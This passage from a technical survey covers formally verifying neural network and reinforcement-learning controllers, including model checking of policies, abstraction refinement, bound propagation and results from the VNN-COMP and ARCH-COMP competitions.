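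Gross's main reply is that larger models cannot be fully enumerated, but the Markov chain of a single policy stays manageable at larger sizes. Gross and co-authors tested this in a 2022 paper, using a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid. On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the policy's chain.

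| Grid | Transitions, full model | States, under policy | Transitions, under policy | Time to build chain | Time to check chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 118.6 million | 1,000,000 | 29.3 million | 52 minutes | 226 seconds |
| 11 × 11 | 212.0 million | 1,771,561 | 52.4 million | 65 minutes | 314 seconds |
| 12 × 12 | 359.8 million | 2,985,984 | 89.2 million | 110 minutes | failed |

The reply is correct, but the gain in this test is small. The three moving objects can each be in 100 places on the smallest grid, which gives 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations. The trained policy reaches all of them, so it only cuts the number of transitions, by a factor of four. Because the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width, a fourfold reduction allows a grid about 26% wider. The platelet policy cut transitions by a factor of 485, but an engineer can't know the factor for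 a new problem before training a policy and running the search.

Time is also a limit. COOL-MC took about three milliseconds per state to build the 10 × 10 chain, most likely because it queries the network for every state. At that rate, building a chain with a billion states would take over a month.

In the sepsis study, Gross first trained the network to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed from the full model, then trained it further under a shield, a filter that replaces forbidden actions. Here the shield replaced every action that wasn't optimal, so it isn't surprising that the trained policy matches the optimum. Because this method starts from the solution of the full model, it also can't be used unchanged on models that are too large to enumerate. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* suggests training on a small model and then checking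 the policy's chain on a larger one. That sounds workable, though none of the three studies tries it.

The second reply is that networks generalize. A computed policy is a table of numbered states and offers nothing for a patient who isn't in the table, while a network that reads 47 measurements can respond to any patient. This is a real advantage, but it's a poor argument for verifying networks by enumeration, because it applies to inputs that the enumeration never visits. Those inputs are also where the dependence on the last fluid dose would cause harm.

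In the bridge paper, Gross argues more modestly that a small model can help debug a policy trained on a larger one. Faults such as the neglect near the end of the 20 years are in the policy itself and may well carry over to similar environments. This seems the strongest of the arguments. A fault in the small model is a good reason to distrust the policy, but finding none is little evidence of how the policy behaves in the larger environment.

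### Policies that choose at random

Gross trained all three networks with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method. Such a network outputs a probability for each action, and during training the program draws an action at random according to those probabilities. COOL-MC turns this into a fixed rule by always taking the most likely action. A certificate for the fixed rule doesn't cover a controller that still draws actions at random after training.

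Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to random choices. The search now follows every action that has a positive probability, and weights each transition by the probability of the action:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2, moving up contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of reaching B.

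In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, where the player has to dodge falling objects, the probability of ever being hit was 0 when the controller always took its most probable action and 1 when it sampled actions from its probabilities. The calculation had no time limit, and over an unlimited game even a very small chance of a wrong move can add up to certainty. In a grid test limited to 100 steps, both methods gave 84%.

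Random choice also removes most of the saving. In Crazy Climber the fixed rule reached 8,192 states, while the random policy reached 40,960, as many as the full model. The grid test went from 625 states to 15,625, again the full number, and the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. This is expected because networks of this type normally give every action at least a tiny probability, so the search has to follow all of them. There is rarely a reason to keep the randomness in a safety-critical controller after training, and removing it makes verification faster and its results more favourable.

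### Finite choices and no memory

Enumeration requires finitely many states and actions. Platelets meet this requirement because they are counted in whole units. A drug infusion rate can take any value within a range, so the sepsis model groups doses into five levels for each treatment. The certificate then covers the levels, not the exact doses within them.

The policy must also be memoryless, meaning its action depends only on the current state. A controller that reacts to the average of the last three readings does not meet this condition. The usual remedy is to add the past readings to the state, but this enlarges the state space. If the platelet controller's state also had to include the size of an earlier order, the product of the variable ranges would grow by a factor of 31, although the number of reachable states might grow much less.

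All three studies also assume that the policy sees the true state. Gross acknowledges that real bridge inspectors sometimes disagree by several points about the same component. A more realistic model would store both a true condition and an inspector's rating for each bridge, which multiplies the number of possible states by up to 1,000. If the controller sees only the ratings, the best policy generally has to remember past inspections, which makes it much harder to find. Checking a fixed policy is easier, because one that reads only the latest ratings still induces an ordinary Markov chain, which Storm can check as before. The obstacle is that the model needs inspection error rates, which are rarely available for real bridge networks.

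## Proofs on simplified models of the environment

Enumeration fails when the closed loop has too many reachable states to visit, or infinitely many because some variables are real numbers. A verifier can instead group the states and search the groups. This smaller model, called an abstraction, helps only if a proof about the groups also holds for the original states.

### When a proof about groups carries over

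Write g(s) for the group that contains state s. An abstraction is safe to use if it meets these requirements:

- Whenever the closed loop can step from s to s′, the abstraction can step from g(s) to g(s′).
- The group of every allowed starting state is a starting group.
- A group that contains even one unsafe state counts as unsafe.

Suppose some run s₀, s₁, …, sₜ of the closed loop ends in an unsafe state. Then g(s₀) is a starting group, every step has a matching step between groups, and g(sₜ) is unsafe, so the abstraction has a run that ends in an unsafe group. If a search of the abstraction finds no such run, the closed loop has none either. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the same justification for proofs on over-approximating models.

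The argument doesn't work in reverse. The abstraction allows a step between two groups if at least one state in the first can move to a state in the second, and the next step may start from a different state in that second group. The abstraction can therefore contain a sequence of steps that no single run of the closed loop could follow.

A model that follows only one typical state per group can miss changes that happen in the real system. In the tank, level 3 leads to 3 or 2, so a model in which level 3 represents both 2 and 3 never leaves that group, although the real tank can drop from 2 to 1. The sepsis model has the same problem because it averages patients, so a proof about it doesn't carry over to individuals.

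### A false alarm in the tank

A simplified model of the tank with demands of 0 or 1 groups its levels into {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. The tank starts at level 2.

| Group | Steps to | Contains an unsafe level |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | {0, 1}, {2, 3} | yes (0) |
| {2, 3} | {0, 1}, {2, 3} | no |
| {4, 5} | {2, 3}, {4, 5} | yes (5) |

The abstraction can step from {2, 3} to {0, 1}, which counts as unsafe, so the verifier reports a violation. But the only real step this corresponds to is from 2 to 1, and level 1 is safe. Splitting {0, 1} into {0} and {1} removes the false alarm. Now {2, 3} leads to itself and to {1}, and {1} leads back to {2, 3}. No unsafe group is reachable, so the proof succeeds. Splitting {4, 5} as well would not have helped, because the tank never reaches those levels.

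Edmund Clarke and four co-authors turned this procedure into an algorithm in 2000. They called it counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, usually shortened to CEGAR:

1. Build the abstraction and search it for a run that ends in an unsafe group.
2. If no such run exists, return a certificate.
3. Otherwise, try to replay the run in the original model. If the replay works, return it as a counterexample.
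4. If the replay fails, split the group where it broke down and go back to step 1.

With a demand of 2, the replay in step 3 would succeed, because level 2 would fall to 0. If the original model has finitely many states, the loop always ends, because each round separates at least two states that shared a group. In the worst case, every group ends up with a single state, and the verifier has slowly enumerated all the states.

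### Groups defined by yes/no questions

Predicate abstraction uses yes/no questions, called predicates, to group states that have the same answers. For the tank, "is the level at least 2?" and "is it at least 4?" produce the three groups above, and adding "is it at least 1?" makes the split. With p questions, there are up to 2ᵖ groups, though many combinations of answers are impossible.

For a learned policy, the verifier checks each possible step between groups to see whether, in some state of the first group, the network chooses an action that leads into the second. Each check involves a single copy of the network rather than one per time step. Early versions relied on people to supply the predicates, which the 2023 review criticized as a lot of extra work. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates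 with a refinement loop that starts with none.

Their loop must handle a kind of false alarm that doesn't arise in ordinary predicate abstraction. The environment can allow the next step of the abstract run while the network outputs a different action in the state the replay has reached. In the tank, the pump runs at level 1 but not at level 2, so if the two levels were grouped, an abstract run could reach level 1 and continue as if the pump were off. The remedy that worked best compares the state reached with another state in the group where the network does output the required action, and adds questions about the variables in which the two differ.

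Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies on planning puzzles, such as restacking blocks without ever having too many on the table. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per policy, the tool proved 14 safe, found real violations in 6 and left 7 undecided. Five of the proofs show how the cost varies:

| Puzzle | Neurons per hidden layer | Final number of predicates | Rounds | Time |
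|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 19 | 10 | 9 seconds |
| 6 blocks | 16 | 40 | 23 | 4 minutes |
| 6 blocks | 64 | 34 | 19 | 99 minutes |
| 8 blocks | 16 | 64 | 32 | 8.1 hours |
| 8 sliding tiles | 64 | 128 | 66 | 11.7 hours |

For six blocks, verifying the larger network took 23 times as long even though it needed fewer predicates, so most of the extra time went into reasoning about the network. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, but it was the faster tool on three of the six unsafe ones.

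*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to environments with random outcomes, such as a block that sometimes slips. A counterexample is then a set of runs, rather than a single run, that all start from the same real state and whose probabilities add up to more than the allowed limit. The tool tightens upper and lower bounds on the worst-case failure probability, without a limit on the number of steps.

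The tool finished 16 of 32 cases. In ten of these, it proved that the policy fails with a probability of at least 95% from some starting state. In the other six, the upper bounds on the failure probability range from 19% to 41%. For the smallest four-block policy, for example, the tool bounded the failure probability between 37% and 41% in 18 seconds. No finished case established a limit as low as the 5% in the blood bank example, so it is still unclear how well the method handles such requirements. Ten of the unfinished cases ended with an interval from 10% to 100%, which is nearly useless.

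Storm and four other probabilistic model checkers did much worse, finishing only one case in total. The comparison is slightly unfair to enumeration, because these tools received the network translated into their own input languages. The test did not include COOL-MC, which runs the network itself in each state.

### Cells for continuous variables

When the variables are real numbers, the groups are usually cells, small boxes that together cover the state space. For each cell, the verifier computes a set that contains every possible next state and adds a step from that cell to every cell the set touches. This meets the soundness condition even if the set also includes states that cannot occur next.

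Suppose the tank's level can be any real number and demand any amount from 0 to 1. The pump follows the two-neuron formula, so it adds 2 units up to level 1, tapers off between levels 1 and 2, and adds nothing above level 2. With cells one unit wide, the verifier has to treat levels from 1 to 2 together. When it combines the extremes of level, pump output and demand, it gives the same false alarm of a dry tank as it did with whole-number levels.

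Cells half a unit wide are enough for a proof:

| Level now | Pump adds | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 0 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 0 | 2 to 3.5 |

Every next level lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so this range is an invariant and the tank is always safe. The range is somewhat wider than necessary, since the levels from 1 to 3 also form an invariant.

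The tank's equation only adds and subtracts. For more complicated dynamics, the verifier can first replace the equations with simpler ones and a margin of error. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) uses a small neural network for this. A learning program fits the network to sample points of the true dynamics, and a second program tries to prove that the error stays within the margin everywhere. If the second program finds a point where the error is too large, it adds that point to the samples and the learning program refits the network. Once the proof succeeds, the network with its margin is a sound over-approximation of the true dynamics.

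### Intervals of probability

Random noise adds a difficulty because the probability of moving to another cell can vary within a cell. Suppose the tank's demand is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next level is below 2 with probability 1 from level 2, and with probability 0.5 from level 2.5. The abstraction therefore records the interval from 0.5 to 1 for the cell between these levels. Halving the cell to levels 2 to 2.25 narrows the interval to 0.75 to 1.

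A model with such intervals is an interval Markov decision process. To get a safe upper bound on the probability of failure, the verifier uses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. In the blood bank example with three stock levels, "low" might cover several amounts of stock, with a probability of running out the next day between 0.05 and 0.15. The probability of running out within three days is then between 1.8% and 5.4%, instead of 3.6%. If the requirement is at most 5%, the verifier must split the "low" group before it can prove that the requirement is met.

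*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two ways to obtain the intervals. One estimates them from sampled data, and the other uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the next state can change as the current state changes. The sampled intervals hold only with a stated level of confidence. The Lipschitz method enlarges the set of next states, so it can add steps that never appear in the samples, with intervals that start at zero. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) build the intervals for environment models that are neural networks, with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons in each. They use the abstraction to construct a controller, not to check an existing one.

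*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) verifies trained policies with this kind of model. The environments are deterministic, but the policies draw their actions at random. For each cell, an optimization program finds the highest and lowest score that the network can give each action, and the tool uses these scores to calculate an interval for the action's probability. If an interval is wider than a chosen threshold, the tool splits the cell. It then computes where each action leads and repeats the process up to a fixed number of steps. Bacci and Parker prove that the highest failure probability in the finished model is never below the true one. Their earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), covered deterministic policies whose actions sometimes fail to take effect, and needed no intervals.

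In one of their tests, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy can raise or lower the following car's speed by 1 metre per second every second, and it fails if the car hits the one in front. All results below are upper bounds on the probability of a collision within seven steps. Octagons are cells with extra, diagonal sides, and merging means the tool drops a new cell if an older one already contains it.

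| Cell shape | Threshold | Merging | Cells | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 12% | 30 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | no | 8,395 | 17% | 64 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | no | 5,895 | 12% | 52 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 7.8% | 60 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 4.0% | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |

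The car and its starting conditions are the same in every row. Since 3.1% is a valid upper bound, almost all of the 62% in the first row comes from the abstraction.

The 3.1% bound on the probability of a collision is less reassuring than it looks. The car may start only 3 metres behind the car in front and at 32 metres per second. Slowing to the front car's speed of 28 metres per second takes 4 seconds, during which the car behind gains 8 metres. If the starting set includes this combination, a collision is certain whatever the policy does, and the bound is low only because the seven steps end before the collision. The tool could handle only about seven steps within three hours.

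### Finer or coarser cells

In the car example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 with unmerged octagons cut the bound from 12% to 3.1%, but took about three times as many cells and three times the run time. The extra computation is worthwhile if the requirement is 5%. If it is 15%, the 12% bound is already enough, because a proof on coarse cells is just as valid as a proof on fine ones.

The shape of the cells can matter more than their number. Bacci and Parker also tested a policy for keeping a ball bouncing over 20 steps. With 6,273 octagonal cells, their tool proved in 33 minutes that the ball never stops during those steps. With 23,337 rectangular cells, it took 91 minutes and showed only that the probability of stopping is at most 0.6%. But choosing a good shape is partly guesswork. For the car, they also tried cells whose sides were chosen to follow the boundaries between the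 network's decisions, and with merging these gave bounds of around 50%.

A coarser model doesn't always reduce run time, either. In measurements that Vinzent and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, run time first falls and then rises as predicates are added by hand. With few predicates, each group covers a large region of inputs, so the solver has to consider many cases inside the network, but adding many predicates makes the number of groups grow very quickly. The best number of predicates is somewhere in between, and nobody knows it before trying. This is a strong practical reason to refine the model step by step, and only where a false alarm occurs.

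Marzari and colleagues note that over-approximations of a closed loop become more conservative as the time horizon grows, so cells that suffice for five steps may be too coarse for fifty. When a proof fails, the upper bound alone doesn't show whether the cells or the policy caused the failure. Determining this requires either a counterexample that replays in the original model or a lower bound like the ones in the 2026 predicate study.

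### Simplifying the controller

A verifier can also simplify the network in the same sound way. For example, if a network outputs max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2), merging the two neurons into 2·max(0, x − 1) never lowers the output. If the merged network stays below a limit, so does the original. If the merged network exceeds the limit, the original may still be below it, so the verifier undoes some of the merging and checks again. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes this loop, which is another form of counterexample-guided refinement.

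The savings are not guaranteed. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) tested CEGAR-NN, a tool of this type, on ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and found that it didn't make them any smaller. CEGAR-NN first has to rewrite the network in a form that is four times as large, and the merging then never made up for this. (The paper promotes a competing tool.)

A more radical approach is to replace the network altogether. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks. A decision tree picks an action through a series of simple comparisons, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", so a solver has far fewer cases to consider. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, runs the system with the current tree, records which action the network would have taken in each state, and trains a new tree on all the records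 so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. For the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that never lost a point in testing. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to get the same score.

In a simplified Pong with one player and a wall, a tree with 31 nodes also had a perfect average over 50 games, but the solver found a game that it loses. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network didn't have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had others. They repaired the tree with one extra comparison and proved in under five seconds that it never loses.

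Imitation does not guarantee that the tree and the network agree outside the recorded states. The tree can fail where the network succeeds, and presumably the reverse can happen too. A proof about the tree therefore may not hold for the network, so the tree has to be the controller that runs. This can reduce performance somewhat. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

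The same paper also contains a proof that doesn't carry over to the original model. For a cart that balances a pole, Bastani and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation and proved that the pole stays up for ten steps. The approximation is close while the pole is nearly upright, but it includes no bound on its error, so it doesn't meet the soundness condition. Strictly speaking, the proof covers only the linear model. The researchers suggest using upper and lower bounds on the equations instead.

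Later work has tried to verify the same controller that is deployed. The 2023 paper on equivalent decision trees for network controllers builds a tree that computes exactly the same function as the network, so a proof about either covers both, though such a tree can become very large. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues train the network to take a cell as input instead of the exact measurement, so it picks one action for the whole cell. If the proof fails, the program makes the cells finer and trains the network again. Having one action per cell removes false alarms caused by mixed decisions within a cell, but the deployed controller must round its measurements to the same cells as in the proof.

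## Tool comparisons on neural network controllers

The tank with real-valued levels needed cells half a unit wide because the verifier combined extremes of level and pump output that never occur together. Most current tools for neural network controllers avoid much of this imprecision by passing linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Two yearly competitions compare such tools, VNN-COMP on networks alone and ARCH-COMP on closed loops.

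### Bounds on a network's output

Bound propagation computes limits on a network's output from limits on its input, one layer at a time. Take a network with two neurons:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), with x between 0 and 2

The simplest method passes intervals forward through the network. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The true range is 0 to 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1 because the two neurons' outputs rise together. The interval method gives a wider range because it treats the two outputs as independent.

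Linear bound propagation keeps it by placing each neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z never changes sign, both lines coincide with the neuron and nothing is lost. If z can lie anywhere from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the neuron is "unstable", and the lines are

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ),

where the verifier may choose any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the first neuron is simply x. The second is unstable, with z = x − 1 between −1 and 1, so its upper line is x/2. Therefore y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never below 0. With α = 0, y is at most x, which can be as high as 2. With α = 1, y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, which gives the true range.

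The verifier can also split the input at x = 1. Below 1, the second neuron is off and y = x. Above 1, both neurons are active and y = 1. Together, the two halves give an output range of 0 to 1 for any choice of α. The verifier still needs linear formulas after splitting, since plain intervals on the upper half allow any value from 0 to 2.

Choosing a good slope doesn't always remove the need to split. If x can range from −1 to 2, both neurons are unstable, and the best possible slope (α = 2/3) gives an upper bound of only 4/3 on y. Splitting at x = 1 lowers the bound to 1, the true maximum.

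### Branch and bound

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before it, until only the network's inputs remain. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The "α" refers to the slopes of these bounds, which the program tunes by gradient descent, and the "β" refers to extra multipliers that incorporate information from neuron splits into the bounds.

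A typical run goes as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample by starting from many inputs and following the gradient towards a violation.
2. If the search finds none, compute linear bounds over the whole input range.
3. If these bounds are too loose, split the range in two and bound each piece separately.
4. Discard every piece on which the property is proved and split the others again, until no pieces remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

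The choice of which input to split matters a lot. It usually works better to multiply each input's width by the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound, and halve the input with the largest product, than to simply halve the widest input. For example, if the bound is 0.1a + 5b, and a has width 10 while b has width 1, the products are 1 and 5, so the program splits b even though a is ten times as wide.

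Much of the method's speed comes from graphics processors, which can bound tens of thousands of pieces of the input region at once. The worst case is still hard because the underlying problem is NP-complete. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 pieces for a controller with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. Verifiers for networks with many inputs therefore tend to split unstable neurons into active and inactive cases instead.

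### Results on networks alone

VNN-COMP tests open-loop verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from the eight teams reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems and a total time limit of 147.5 hours. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA.

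The smallest networks have about 100 parameters and belong to a benchmark designed to test the verifiers themselves. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Only about a tenth of the problems in the main track come directly from control. The largest group of these is the 186 problems on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the family Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex in 2017. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence of which tool suits a small controller.

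A tool's rank also depends on how many benchmarks it entered, because the final score adds up its scores from all of them. The tool nnenum entered 12 of the 30 and finished eleventh. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, entered all 30 and finished ninth. Its higher rank doesn't make it a better verifier than nnenum for a ReLU controller.

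A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, so one mistake cancels 15 successes. But the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof can pass unnoticed on a problem where every counterexample is hard to find. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, may declare a property proved after sampling and optimization, and its own developer calls these results unsound. Vibecheck's second place is impressive for a tool that its team created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, but the place measures the answers it gave, not whether its code is sound. (Wrong verdicts by verifiers have turned up in separate tests.)

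The organizers tightened the check on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, so one tool could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample that met only the relaxed constraints, and both counted as correct. Now the input must meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the specification by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

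### Why reachable sets grow

To verify a closed loop, a tool starts with the set of allowed starting states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. Any states in a set that the system cannot actually reach are carried into the next calculation, so the error can build up.

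This can happen quickly in the tank with real-valued levels, which starts at level 2. Demand lies between 0 and 1, and the pump follows its two-neuron formula.

| Step | Range from plain intervals | Range from linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | −1 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | −2 to 8 | 1 to 3 |

With plain intervals, the computed range of tank levels widens by 3 units in every step after the first, 2 from the pump and 1 from the demand. The real range does not keep widening, because the pump runs only when the level is low.

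Linear bounds preserve that fact. For levels x between 1 and 2, the pump adds 2(2 − x), so with demand w the next level is x + 2(2 − x) − w = 4 − x − w, which lies between 1 and 3. In step 3 the level can be anywhere from 1 to 3, and the neuron max(0, 2 − x) is unstable. With the slope α = ½, the next level is at least x + (2 − x) − 1 = 1 and at most x + (3 − x) = 3. The range no longer grows, so it is an invariant and the proof covers all later steps. With α = 0, the lower bound would be x − 1, which can be 0, and the false alarm of a dry tank would return.

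The shape of the sets causes a separate error, called wrapping. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. A square of possible states keeps its size but turns onto its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the tool keeps only the box, the box grows by the same factor at every step. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and as high.

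Some tools use zonotopes to reduce wrapping. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments in chosen directions, so it can slant and turn with the system. Nonlinear plants add further error, which many tools handle with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. If other methods fail, a tool can divide the starting set into small boxes and analyse each one separately, but this takes many more runs.

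### The closed-loop competition in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. Participants submitted their tools in containers that ran on the same hardware (*ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, 2026).

The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables. Their neural network controllers are much smaller than typical VNN-COMP networks, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. For example, the quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the docking spacecraft's has two of 256.

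Several benchmarks contain more than one problem. CORA proved 14 properties, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. CROWN-Reach also proved 14 and refuted 7, and left 1 undecided. JuliaReach proved 11, refuted 4 and left 2 undecided. immrax reported results for only 6 problems. The table gives proof times in seconds for selected problems.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
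| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 227 (smaller start) | unknown | no result |

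No tool is best on every problem. CORA took half a minute to verify the quadrotor, while CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes, took almost an hour. But CORA could not determine whether the double pendulum that CROWN-Reach proved safe in about a minute was safe. The number of state variables is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the two hardest problems have four each.

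The two navigation rows use the same plant and network architecture. The second controller was trained on whole sets of uncertain states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first. This is probably the competition's most practical result for an engineer who can still retrain the controller.

Sasaki and colleagues list the failures as "unknown", not as time-outs. The tools usually finished their calculations, but the sets they computed were too wide to show whether the property held. Some tools could prove the property for a smaller starting set. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor when the range of each of the six uncertain starting values was 100 times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA verified the cart and pole for about 2.6% of the intended starting volume, but the results table marks it as verified, with only an asterisk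 to indicate the smaller set.

The cart-pole system is hard to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property extends to 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 control steps. By the end, the cart's position and the pole's angle must both be within 0.001 of zero.

For the docking spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues blame the property, which sets a speed limit that rises with the distance from the target:

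speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The starting set makes this worse. At its nearest corner, the distance is about 99 and the speed limit is about 0.403, while the highest allowed starting speed is 0.396. That leaves a margin under 2%, so even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit immediately. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities. CORA's sets also grow explosively over the 40 seconds, while simulated runs remain stable.

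The year before, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, reported results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. NNV was not included in 2026. The verdicts of the other four hardly changed, and the set of solvable problems on these benchmarks barely grew, though one year is a short time. The main difference is speed. JuliaReach's time fell from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum and from 232 to 66 seconds for one problem with a spring-mounted cart. Its developers had rewritten libraries that newer versions of the Julia compiler had slowed down, so some of this gain may only restore earlier speed.

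The tools ran on the same hardware, so their run times are comparable, but these times exclude the work of tuning each tool for the benchmarks. Each team had to choose, for instance, how finely to divide the starting set. JuliaReach verified the unicycle in 7 seconds after its developers had divided the starting set into 21 boxes and chosen three numerical parameters. Such tuning may take hours or days, and an engineer with a new plant would have to do it again.

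### Branch and bound across time steps

Many closed-loop tools bound the network with one method and the plant with another, and combine the results at every step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, instead build one large graph with a copy of the network and the plant's equations for each step. Their program CLIPPER then runs branch and bound on the whole graph.

CLIPPER puts a grid over the states and encloses each nonlinear plant equation between piecewise linear surfaces. It relaxes these surfaces to one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, whose slopes it can tune in the same way as α. The verifier can then treat the plant's equations as another layer of the network. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the grid and bounds each part separately.

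CLIPPER can also split on a state in the middle of a run. For example, it might separate runs in which a vehicle is left of some line at step 15 from runs in which it is to the right. In two tests with 96 pieces each, allowing such splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25% longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. Times are in seconds.

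| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Spring-mounted cart, first property | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | inconclusive | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | inconclusive | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 865 | 265 | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 105.5 | 7.4 | inconclusive | unsupported |
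| Quadrotor | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |

CLIPPER produced a result on 10 of the 12 problems, compared with 8 for CORA and 7 for immrax. Six of CLIPPER's results are proofs, and the other four are reachable sets for properties that don't hold, included to measure speed and precision. Its clearest gain is over OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, older tools that translate both the network and the plant into mixed-integer programs. CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than these tools on every problem they support.

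CLIPPER's advantage over CORA is less clear. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the plant's motion rotates the reachable set. CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which overestimate rotated sets (the wrapping effect), so it needs more splits to compensate.

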